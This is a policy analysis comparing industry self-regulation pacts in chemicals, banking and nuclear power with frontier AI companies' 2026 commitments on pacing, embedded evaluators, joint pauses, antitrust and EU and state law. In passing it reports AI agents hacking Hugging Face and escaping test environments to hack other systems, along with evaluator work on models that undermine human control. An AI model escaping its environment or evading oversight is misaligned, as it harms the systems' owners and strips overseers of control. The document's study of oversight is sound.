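King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), tested whether members cleaned up faster than other chemical companies. They used the emissions that US factories must report to the government, covering 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then estimated what a plant of a given size and line of business would normally emit, and scored each company by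 how far its plants were above or below that level.

The companies that joined tended to be large and well known, but they polluted more than similar companies that stayed out. After 1990, members improved more slowly than non-members. This difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox compared each company only with itself over time, but few companies joined or left during the period, so that test had little data to draw on. The study is therefore better evidence that the programme failed to speed up members' progress than that it slowed them down.

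Members improved no faster after 1990 than before, while the rest of the industry sped up. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have turned critics' attention to the companies outside it. A simple before-and-after comparison would have been misleading, because the industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the decade, which the association could have presented as a success.

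### Why poor performers join

Economists call this problem adverse selection. A voluntary programme attracts the members its organisers least want, because those members gain most from the protection it gives them against blame. A chemical company that has an accident can cite its membership as evidence that it followed accepted practice, so membership is most useful to companies that are likely to have accidents.

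Suppose membership costs 2 in fees and paperwork, and saves a clean company 1 in lawsuits and bad publicity but a dirty company 5. If nobody checks what members do, only the dirty company joins. If the association made the dirty company spend another 4 on cleaning up, it would stay out too. Membership would then be a better sign of quality, and might be worth more than 2 to the clean company. This invented example shows why stricter rules can attract better members even as they put others off.

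Responsible Care didn't collapse, and King and Lenox found no sign that its membership was getting worse. In *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities*, Lenox (2003) explains that companies such as Dow and DuPont had so much to lose from the industry's bad reputation that they benefited from continuing, even if others did little.

The association also had a financial reason to be lenient with its members, since it depended on their fees. In 1996 it began giving the names of lagging companies to a committee of its board, and board members and staff urged those companies to do more. Some of the companies reportedly resigned in response (Nash, *Industry Codes of Practice*, 2002).

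### Did the programme do any good?

Later research confirmed the disappointing results on pollution. In *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) estimated that between 1988 and 2001, membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants outside the programme. They tried to separate the programme's effect from the kind of company that joined by using factors that made a company more likely to join but shouldn't have directly affected pollution at the plant in question, such as the characteristics of the company's other plants.

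*Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (2013), by the same two researchers, found much better results on safety. It estimated that membership prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants, a reduction of 69%. A different statistical method gave only 0.66, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. Companies may have taken safety more seriously because an accident can wreck their own plant and make national news, while routine emissions mostly harm the neighbours.

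Responsible Care may also have protected the industry's reputation. Barnett and King's *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (2008) found that an accident at one chemical company harmed the others more after Bhopal than before, and that this harm shrank again once the programme existed. This helped the companies but gave them less reason to worry about one another's behaviour. If members were polluting no less, the public was reassured but got little in return.

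The association required outside certification from 2005. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found that, on average, certification had no discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 plants.

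Part of the reason may be that companies had to show auditors only that they had a system for setting and reviewing environmental goals, not that they had reached any particular level of emissions, according to an earlier draft of the emissions study (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013). The law had also come to require most of what the programme did, which left less for the auditors to add. According to Quality Digest, only 25% of Responsible Care went beyond legal requirements by 2002, compared with 87% in 1988.

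Outside audits seem to have worked better under ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management on which the association modelled its certification. The 2013 draft describes two careful studies, one by Potoski and Prakash, which found that plants with ISO 14001 certificates cut pollution more than plants without them. It isn't clear why a similar audit had no measurable effect in Responsible Care.

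### The chemical distributors expelled members

Chemical distributors, which buy from manufacturers and sell to other businesses, set up a stricter programme of their own in 1991. Nash describes how their association enforced it:

- In the early 1990s, it suspended several companies that missed the deadline for their first self-assessment. All of them later complied and rejoined.
- In 1995, it ended the membership of three companies that refused to send their environmental policies to an outside verifier.
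- After a vote in 1998 to require on-site audits, it removed nine companies that refused to have one.

The distributors accepted these rules because their suppliers cared about the results. Responsible Care required manufacturers to check how distributors handled their chemicals, so a distributor could face a different audit from each supplier. A single outside audit was less trouble than many, and a company that refused it risked losing business. But the association kept secret the names of the companies it removed, so the public couldn't avoid them.

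Lenox and Nash compared four trade association programmes, using data on more than 4,000 US companies in the chemical, textile, and pulp and paper industries. Lenox reports that at least one programme tended to attract dirtier companies and another attracted cleaner ones. The programmes that avoided adverse selection had a history of expelling members. This fits the theory, but four programmes are too few to rule out other explanations. The comparison also covers only who joined, and Nash noted in 2002 that nobody had yet tested whether the distributors' tougher programme reduced pollution.

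### The banks' alliance fell apart in ten months

Banks formed the Net-Zero Banking Alliance in April 2021 with United Nations backing. Members promised to align the emissions financed by their lending with net zero by 2050 and to set targets for 2030, according to ESG Today's *Net Zero Banking Alliance Drops Requirement to Align Financing with 1.5°C*. Three years later, the alliance had 143 members with $74 trillion between them, according to Sustainable Investor's *NZBA sets more ambitious climate targets*. Members had just voted to tighten the rules by including the emissions of companies they help to issue shares and bonds.

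The departures began after Donald Trump won the US presidential election in November 2024:

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late December 2024 to early January 2025 | Goldman Sachs, Wells Fargo, Bank of America, Citigroup, Morgan Stanley and JPMorgan Chase left |
| Early 2025 | Five leading Canadian banks left |
| 15 April 2025 | The remaining members loosened the rules, and Triodos Bank left in protest |
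| By late August 2025 | Several more prominent banks left |
| 27 August 2025 | The alliance paused its work and asked members to vote on ending membership |
| 3 October 2025 | The alliance announced that it was closing immediately |

Some US lawmakers had alleged that membership in the alliance broke antitrust law, as Jessop (2025) reported for Reuters. Republican state attorneys general were also investigating banks, and ESG Dive noted that some banks that left the alliance and retreated on climate had escaped such investigations. Leaving could therefore reduce an American bank's legal and political risks.

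The alliance responded by asking less of its members. Global Trade Review's *Net Zero Banking Alliance backpedals on climate goals* reports that the new guidelines only "recommended" targets that had been mandatory. Banks also no longer had to aim to limit warming to 1.5°C, only to "well below" 2°C while "striving for" 1.5°C. The alliance's chair, who hoped the changes would encourage more banks to join, said 90% of members supported them.

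More banks left over the summer despite the looser rules, and the alliance closed less than six months after the vote. It might have closed even sooner without the change. Weaker targets make membership easier for a bank that finds the old ones too hard to meet, but they did little about the main problem, which was that politicians were attacking banks for being members at all.

Lowering a pact's standards to keep reluctant members can also drive away committed ones. Triodos, a Dutch bank that specialises in sustainable finance and was one of the keenest members, left over the new guidelines, which it said lacked the necessary urgency.

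The departures hurt the alliance more than the drop in membership suggests. According to BankTrack, a campaign group, the alliance had 129 members at the time of the April vote, only a tenth fewer than a year earlier. But the six largest American banks had left, and the remaining members had to decide whether to keep accepting limits that these competitors had escaped.

Leaving the alliance didn't automatically cancel a bank's own climate targets, and any bank can still use the alliance's guidance. But the banks no longer have a shared commitment that outsiders can hold them to.

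### Nuclear operators had good reasons to stay

American nuclear operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. They had seen the accident turn the public against the whole industry. Barnett and King quote INPO's founding chairman as saying, "Each licensee is a hostage of each other licensee."

INPO sends experienced plant operators to inspect each member's plants. It keeps the findings private but requires the members' chief executives to attend a meeting where they discuss them. Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) credits much of INPO's success to this arrangement. Michael Morris, chairman of American Electric Power, said he always knew what was going on at the company's Cook nuclear plant but was less clear about two of its coal units. The meetings make it hard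 for chief executives to delegate safety and forget about it, and they put careless ones in an awkward position among their peers.

The operators also have a financial interest in one another's safety. Under the US Price-Anderson Act, if a serious accident causes more damage than the responsible plant's insurance covers, the other operators have to contribute. Devanney, a blogger who admires INPO and is scathing about its government counterpart, writes that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance. If that is right, membership is in practice compulsory, since an operator can't run a plant without insurance.

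INPO also has a powerful regulator behind it, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. King and Lenox report that INPO had twice shared its assessment of a plant with the Commission, which then inspected for itself and in one case ordered a shutdown. INPO therefore doesn't need harsh penalties of its own. An operator that left would still have to satisfy the Commission, but without help from INPO's inspectors.

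In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the main study of INPO, Rees judged it a surprising success. But Rees based this on a detailed history of one industry, and nobody can repeat King and Lenox's comparison of members with non-members, because every American nuclear operator belongs to INPO. In a working paper on Responsible Care, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger note that this problem is common when almost every company in an industry joins a programme at the same time. Three Mile Island also gave the regulator and the operators strong reasons to improve safety, so the improvement can't be credited to INPO alone.

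The features that made it hard to leave also occurred together, so it is difficult to know which mattered most. King and Lenox point to the regulator, and also note that few companies were involved and that government regulation limited competition between them.

### Which of these do AI companies resemble?

The table compares the three pacts with the White House accord of September 2026.

| Pact | What a member loses by leaving | Outside checks | Regulator in reserve | Does one member's accident hurt the rest? |
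|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care | Some protection for its reputation | None required until 2005 | Pollution laws applied, but no regulator enforced the codes | Yes, especially after Bhopal |
| Net-Zero Banking Alliance | Very little; American banks escaped political pressure | Banks reported on themselves | None, and some officials were hostile | Not in the same way |
| INPO | Probably its insurance, as well as its peers' help | Regular inspections by experienced operators | A regulator that can shut plants | Yes, and the law makes them share the cost |
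| White House accord | Good publicity and perhaps the administration's goodwill | Companies have promised to hire auditors | No regulator enforces the accord | To some extent |

AI companies' voluntary pacts most resemble Responsible Care in its early years. The Frontier Model Forum, for example, also depends on members' fees and asks for safety procedures rather than particular results. There is little sign so far that the least careful AI companies join pacts for cover. Forum members scored best on the White House pledges, but those scores were based on what companies chose to publish. King and Lenox could detect adverse selection only because the law made chemical plants report their emissions, members and non-members alike, and nobody has comparable figures on how safe each AI company's models are.

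The accord's signatories have promised to hire outside auditors. If the auditors only confirm that a company has a process for testing its models, they may change as little as the chemical industry's auditors did under Responsible Care. They would be more useful if they also tested the models and reported how well the safeguards worked.

The banks' alliance shows how quickly politics can change the risks of belonging to a pact. An AI company that left the accord today might anger the White House, which gives it a reason to stay. It would lose that reason if this administration or the next lost interest, and it could have a reason to leave if officials began to treat safety pacts as illegal cooperation between competitors. Weakening the terms would then do little to keep companies in. A pact could also lose much of its value if its largest members left, even if most of the others stayed, as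 with the banks.

AI companies share two of the conditions that helped INPO. Only a few companies are at the frontier, and trouble at one can create problems for the others. OpenAI's trouble on government websites, for example, put pressure on its rivals. But no law makes AI companies pay for one another's accidents, and a company may even gain customers when a rival has one.

Competition may be the biggest difference between the nuclear and AI industries. A nuclear operator could usually help another run its reactors safely without losing business, but AI companies compete for the same customers, and sharing safety lessons can reveal how capable their models are.

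## Can competitors promise jointly to slow down?

A company that weakens a safeguard because its rivals lack it could promise to keep the safeguard as long as they keep theirs. In 2026, the heads of several leading AI companies said publicly that the industry should slow down, and Anthropic and OpenAI each held back some of their work. But by early December, no two companies had publicly promised each other to slow down. One reason is that American antitrust law could treat such a promise as an illegal agreement not to compete.

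### Many supported a slowdown, but few promised anything

Anthropic came close to making a conditional offer in June, when its in-house institute published an essay on recursive self-improvement, the process by which AI systems design and build their own successors. The institute wrote, "We expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause" if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. Felstead (2026) notes in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a market leader was saying it was prepared to stop work on its most lucrative products. But Anthropic did not promise to slow down or pause. It also said that a credible pause needs rules on what starts it, what ends it and who decides, and it didn't propose any.

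On 28 July, employees of several AI companies published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), with 1,171 signatures. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI research. The signatories included Dario Amodei of Anthropic and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, but none of the signatories promised to slow down. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, added that he would like companies to start designing the tools voluntarily, before the government got involved.

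Amodei made a firmer proposal on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). Pacing meant giving companies enough time to make their models safe, and outside evaluators enough time to confirm it, without halting training altogether. He said he was convinced because AI had been speeding up its own development since roughly the summer and OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face. He feared that in 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet. He thought the 2023 calls for a pause had made little sense, because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much about these dangers from them.

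Amodei proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing, "employee-like" access, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this immediately, whatever other companies did.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to how fast AI can advance unchecked. Amodei said that some of this would be legally difficult and would need government support.
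3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Three rivals endorsed the essay within nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Elon Musk wrote that "Dario is right", and Sam Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier". Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, thought the direction was correct but said the details needed work. Only Altman added a promise, calling the evaluators a great idea and saying "we will do the same" in a post quoted in *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026).

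| Statement | Promised outright | Depends on others | Only endorsed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's essay, June | Nothing | Anthropic "expects" to slow down or pause if its rivals verifiably do | Giving the world the option to slow down |
| Employees' statement, 28 July | Nothing | Tools for pacing, which need government support | Slowing down if it proves necessary |
| Amodei's first essay, 12 September | Outside evaluators at Anthropic | Joint standards and limits on speed | Coordination with authoritarian governments |
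| Altman, 12 September | The same at OpenAI | Nothing specific | Pacing |
| Musk, 12 September | Nothing | Nothing specific | Amodei's essay |
| Hassabis, 12 September | Nothing | Nothing specific | The direction of Amodei's essay |
| Amodei's second essay, 30 November | Several delays at Anthropic, which it can end | Legal limits on the whole industry | Nothing further |

### Anthropic let evaluators in, and OpenAI let them in part of the way

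Amodei said the evaluators were the key to verifying any promise to slow down. Rivals can see whether a company has released a model, but not whether it is training one.

On 15 October, Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving a team from METR employee-like access. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic can't veto their conclusions. They work in Anthropic's offices with its equipment and internal tools. The company can still require them to redact some sensitive findings (*Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, EconoTimes, 2026).

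These terms are much better than METR's earlier ones. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) saw only the report itself when they wrote their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing. For METR's November assessment, Anthropic redacted most of the best evidence. Evaluators who see more confidential material will have to leave more out of what they publish. But METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them, so readers know how much they have to take on trust.

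OpenAI took longer and offered less. On 16 November, it announced agreements with four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*:

- Apollo Research, which studies whether models scheme against their developers, is sending six people for four months. They will look for attempts by models to undermine human control and check whether OpenAI would notice.
- Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's internal alignment tests.
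- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date.
- Goodfire, which analyses the inner workings of models, will help OpenAI's researchers monitor and debug training.

These are useful projects, but few employees work under such conditions. In *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four groups seemed to be allowed to talk to staff and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

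Under the terms set out in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this right to explain the limits of its work an essential part of the deal.

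OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of evaluation, that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them. Tomek Korbak called Altman's promise of 12 September an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI now wanted to walk back quietly. Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face hack until the company fired him and two other safety staff. Mowshowitz thinks the pilot may well satisfy the White House accord of 29 September, as OpenAI says it does, but doesn't fulfill Altman's earlier promise.

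None of the four groups is responsible for checking how fast OpenAI is developing new models, and METR's first assessment covers a single training run. If OpenAI promised to slow down jointly with its rivals, these evaluators couldn't tell them whether it had.

### What Anthropic did on its own in November

Amodei's second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), is mostly about legislation. He wrote that no one should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution, because a single defector is enough to put the public at risk. Stanton (2026) summarises his five principles in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*:

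1. Companies assess the risks whenever they start training a frontier model or using one internally, and disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies, or organisations they license, test the models. The government can block a release, and also internal training or use.
3. Every frontier company admits evaluators with roughly employee-like access.
4. A speed limit prevents full recursive self-improvement. For example, companies would have to wait before using a much more capable model to improve its successors.
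5. The law limits how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

*AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) reports that, for the fifth principle, Amodei suggests capability thresholds that block a model unless its safety and security have improved to match.

Anthropic also took several steps without waiting for its rivals or the law. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research on making future models more capable, though safety and security teams can use it. It has delayed the initial training of its next model until at least January and paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. Dozens of technical staff have moved from capabilities teams to safety and security, and over 100 more are following.

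Anthropic's own waiting period is at most a quarter as long as the 60 to 90 days Amodei recommended for a legal one, as The Straits Times pointed out in *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). To illustrate the difference, suppose a company needs 120 days of research to build its next model, and its newest model would double the pace of that research.

| Wait before using the new model | Days until the next model is ready |
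|---|---|
| None | 60 |
| 14 days | 67 |
| 60 days | 90 |
| 90 days | 105 |

The 14-day wait delays this company by only a week, because its researchers keep working at the old pace during it. Amodei says Anthropic may lengthen the wait over time, and that even a short one prevents a new model from being used immediately to develop the next generation.

Parekh reports that Amodei describes the voluntary steps as experiments, not permanent commitments. This is more candid than the original pause commitment, but it means Anthropic could end all of them next month without breaking its word. Outsiders can easily check one of the steps because they would notice a new release. Only someone inside the company could confirm that Anthropic had kept a finished model out of its research for two weeks, which is a good task for METR's team.

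### How a conditional promise would work

Anthropic's promise to match careful competitors is conditional too, but Anthropic judges for itself whether the condition has been met. In a joint promise, the companies would agree on the conditions in advance and let someone else judge whether they have been met.

The most developed design is Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett's *Coordinated Pausing* (2023). Under this scheme, evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer pauses some work on it, and the other developers are told and pause work on similar models. The developers then study the danger, build safeguards, and resume once they reach agreed safety thresholds.

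A joint speed limit could work in a similar way. Suppose that five companies lead the field, and each would wait 60 days before using a new model to improve the next one, but only if the others did too. They might agree on these terms:

- The wait starts when a company finishes training a model that clearly beats every existing model on agreed tests.
- Nobody has to wait until all five companies have signed.
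- Evaluators at each company check what the new model is used for, and warn the other four within a week if they find a breach.
- The agreement expires after a year unless the companies renew it.
- A company can leave if it gives 60 days' notice, and the others are then free too.

The trigger needs a measure that all five companies accept. OpenAI recently published figures on its models' perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen, and Parekh reports that Amodei gave the company credit for this measure. Perplexity figures would be hard to dispute, but later stages of training can make a model much better at hacking without improving its predictions, so the companies would probably also need tests of dangerous abilities.

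Simple promises are easier to verify. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that people are talking about "verifying" and "auditing" before there is much to verify, because companies seldom make standardised claims about safety and there are no settled methods for measuring the risk of losing control. This is a serious problem for a promise to pause until a model is safe, but less so for a promise not to use a model for 60 days, which evaluators could check from records of who used it and for what.

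How soon evaluators report also matters. If one company secretly starts using its new model on the first day and the others find out after a week, it gains a week. If the evaluators report every three months, it could gain the full 60 days.

An end date reassures companies that they aren't giving up control indefinitely. In Alaga and Schuett's scheme, a pause could last for years if nobody found a way to reach the safety thresholds. With an end date, the companies would have to decide whether to continue when it arrived, although a company that wanted to race could wait for the date to pass.

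The hardest term to write covers what happens when a member leaves. A threat to end the pact is more believable here than in the earlier example of six firms, because companies that kept waiting would fall further behind the one that had left and would probably want to resume. A company that left would therefore gain only a short head start before it faced the same race again.

But this also makes a slowdown fragile. If the agreement requires all five companies, any one of them can end it by leaving. If it requires only four, it can survive one departure, but the other four have to hold back while a rival pulls ahead. A compromise would let the remaining companies shorten their waits to match the rival's. Which companies take part matters more than how many, since four companies holding back would achieve little if the fifth were already in the lead.

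### Why antitrust law gets in the way

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". A company that pauses by itself hasn't made an agreement, so it faces little risk. Felstead explains that a joint pause is, in form, an agreement among competitors to stop developing and releasing products. Courts usually treat agreements to limit output, like price-fixing, as illegal "per se", meaning they don't consider the companies' reasons for agreeing.

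The risk therefore depends on how firmly the companies commit to one another. Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of their scheme:

| Version | What makes a company pause | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Public pressure; each company decides for itself | Low |
| Pausing agreement | A promise to the other companies | High; a court might find it illegal per se |
| Mutual auditor | A separate contract with an auditor that all the companies share | Easier to defend, but still significant |
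| Legal requirement | The law | Largely disappears |

A shared auditor helps because the companies don't sign anything with each other. But if one company's failed test stops another company's work, their contracts with the auditor still form a joint restriction. The terms that would make a slowdown effective, such as firm commitments, warnings to rivals, verification and penalties for leaving, would also help a plaintiff prove an agreement in court. All of the terms in the 60-day example would be useful evidence.

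Public statements are harder to classify. If Anthropic announces that it will slow down when its rivals do, and they announce the same, a court might infer an agreement from the exchange even though nobody has signed a contract. The endorsements of 12 September were probably too vague to create much legal risk. Matching announcements with dates and thresholds would create more.

Courts judge some agreements between competitors by weighing their benefits for competition against their harms, instead of applying the per se rule. Even then, safety may not count as a benefit. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this defense "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act".

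Felstead thinks courts might treat a pause more leniently if it follows failed tests, because the potential harm from AI is catastrophic and falls mostly on people who never bought anything from the companies. But a company's lawyers have to consider years of litigation, triple damages, class actions and state attorneys general, who can sue even if federal officials approve the pause. These risks could lead a company not to join, even if it would eventually win in court.

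There are three main ways to reduce the risk:

- **Guidance from the antitrust agencies.** The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission have opened a joint inquiry into collaboration between competitors. They could explain when they would weigh the benefits of a joint pause instead of treating it as illegal per se. This is the quickest remedy, but it wouldn't bind state attorneys general or private plaintiffs.
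- **A law.** If Congress required companies to stop at certain thresholds, obeying would plainly not be a conspiracy. Congress could also exempt a narrow kind of safety agreement. Felstead prefers a legal requirement but thinks it the least likely remedy in the near term, and opposes any general exemption for AI companies.
- **A government convenor.** Officials could call the companies together, set the terms and supervise them. But informal approval is weak protection. In 1940, the Supreme Court rejected oil companies' argument that officials had known about and tolerated their scheme to raise petrol prices.

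A convenor would therefore work best with legal backing. The Defense Production Act, for example, gives companies a defence against antitrust claims when they carry out certain voluntary agreements sponsored and approved by the government. It is uncertain whether the Act could cover a slowdown in AI, because Congress wrote it mainly to increase production.

Antitrust law explains why the companies haven't signed a joint pause, but it doesn't explain their delay on steps each could take alone. It doesn't stop OpenAI from letting evaluators read its Slack messages, or Google and xAI from announcing their own waiting periods.

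### Would a slowdown just help China?

The most common objection is that Chinese developers would catch up while American companies waited. Amodei partly agrees. He wrote in September that slowing down by more than the American lead would let projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party pull ahead. He proposes protecting the lead by blocking exports of chips and chipmaking equipment, stopping Chinese companies from using foreign data centres remotely, guarding model weights and preventing rivals from training on American models' answers.

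This is a good argument for a modest slowdown but not for a long one. According to Parekh, Amodei puts the American lead at rarely more than 6 to 12 months. If every American company copied Anthropic's six-week delay, that would use up roughly an eighth to a quarter of the lead. But Amodei also wrote that an extra "year or two" before AI reaches critical levels could greatly reduce the danger. American companies can't gain that much time without losing their lead, unless export controls extend the lead or China slows down too. His third step therefore matters much more than its place at the end of the list suggests.

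### Is this a bid to capture the regulators?

Regulatory capture happens when an industry shapes the rules meant to restrain it. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Dave Karpf agrees with Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but objects to letting the industry police itself. He notes that Anthropic was ahead in the race when Amodei proposed slowing it down. Anthropic was also preparing to go public, and Karpf observes that Amodei wasn't worried enough to delay the sale. Altman, by contrast, said OpenAI would stay private for the rest of the year because it had too much safety work to do.

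Amodei compared the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Karpf replies in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that bank supervisors have an effect only because the government can impose serious penalties. METR can publish an embarrassing report, but it can't fine Anthropic or stop a training run.

In his second essay, Amodei asked for a government that can block models, for states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and for companies to stay liable for harm even when they follow the rules. A company that wanted friendly regulation would usually ask for the opposite, a weak federal law that overrides the states and protects it from lawsuits. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Amodei's proposals in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* and strongly agrees with those on state laws and liability.

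Some of Karpf's suspicion is still justified. If every company slows down equally, the leader stays in front, and a 60-day wait required by law would hurt Anthropic less than one that only Anthropic observed. The company therefore has a selfish reason to want the law. That is a reason for someone other than Anthropic to write the details, though it doesn't make the law a bad idea.

### Sacks's challenge

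On the night Amodei published his first essay, David Sacks dared Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture" or an election-season trick.

Both companies have since done some of what he asked. OpenAI paused training and shelved a model, and Anthropic announced its delays. Neither had the protection of a law or a joint agreement. Anthropic gave up time in a race where, as Amodei says, the American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

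But Sacks's challenge assumes that companies that really believed in the danger would slow down as much as necessary on their own. Such a company may also believe that a long delay would only hand the lead to someone less careful, which was Anthropic's reason for dropping its pause commitment. It can reasonably accept short delays and let in evaluators on its own, so that a longer joint slowdown can be verified. Anthropic has done more of this than OpenAI. In January, Anthropic has to decide whether its safety work is good enough to start training its next model, while OpenAI carries on.

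## What would make the commitments binding?

Anthropic can end its waiting period at any time, and OpenAI can rewrite its framework. Their commitments would be binding only if someone outside the company could judge whether it had kept them and penalize it for breaking them. The EU's AI Act comes closest, because a regulator can find a company's safeguards inadequate and keep the model off the European market. Three American states require companies to follow their own frameworks but let them write the text, and OpenAI and Anthropic have each published a separate legal document that commits them to less than their voluntary policies do on some of the most important points. Most private mechanisms, such as bonds that a company forfeits if it breaks a commitment, are still only ideas.

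### The EU can judge the safeguards themselves

The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, those that could cause large-scale harm. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate these models and restrict their access to the market, as The Next Web (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models*. The Commission can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. At OpenAI's recent revenue of $6.7 billion a quarter, the maximum fine would be roughly $800 million.

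Companies that sign the EU code still write their own frameworks, but they commit to making them "state-of-the-art", which the code defines as going beyond best practice. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a template for a company that wants to satisfy both the code and Californian law. A model reaches one of its sample thresholds if it succeeds half the time at hacking challenges that would take a typical expert eight hours. The company would need security that can stop most attackers from stealing such a model before developing it, and before release it would have to check the identity of anyone who wanted to use the model's advanced hacking abilities.

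The code doesn't prescribe these particular thresholds or safeguards, and METR doesn't believe that the template reduces risks to acceptable levels. A company could therefore write a framework to comply with the law and still leave the risks too high, unless the Commission required more.

A company can also argue that the Act doesn't apply. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission plans to investigate Anthropic and OpenAI formally, possibly this month, because both disclosed that their agents had got out of test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers think the Act's research exemption covers such testing, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* (2026). But the Commission's guidelines, which METR quotes, treat a model's life as beginning with its main training run and require the developer to assess risks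 from then on. If the lawyers are right, no European regulator could enforce promises about training and testing, where the most serious incidents of 2026 began.

Finally, a company could keep a model out of Europe. Few companies would choose to lose their European customers for long, but a company might well delay a European release while it used the model elsewhere.

### Three states make companies follow their own frameworks

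California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 all apply their main duties to "large frontier developers", companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations. Each company must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The laws define a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A company must review its framework every year and publish a justification for any material change within 30 days of making it.

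The table draws on AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, but 2028 for the framework and audits |
| What the framework must describe | How the company "approaches" ten subjects | "In detail", how it "handles" them | How it "approaches" them |
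| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | The same as New York |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Specific protection for whistleblowers | Yes | No | Yes |
| Who can seek the penalty | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |

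The penalties are small because lawmakers cut them. The California State Assembly's analysis of SB 53 shows that the maximum fell from $10 million to $1 million. New York originally planned $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. OpenAI has recently been taking in $1 million about every 20 minutes. Fines could add up because the laws don't define what counts as a single violation. But even a hundred fines at California's maximum would total less than 0.5% of OpenAI's annual revenue.

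A lawsuit could hurt a developer more than the fine, because the attorney general could demand internal documents and question staff under oath, and customers and investors would follow the case. But none of the three laws lets the state block a model on the grounds that its developer broke its own framework.

A company's simplest way out of a commitment is still to change the text first and justify the change later. The state might argue that the old framework binds the company until it publishes the replacement, but the laws don't settle this. They also don't require the justification to be good.

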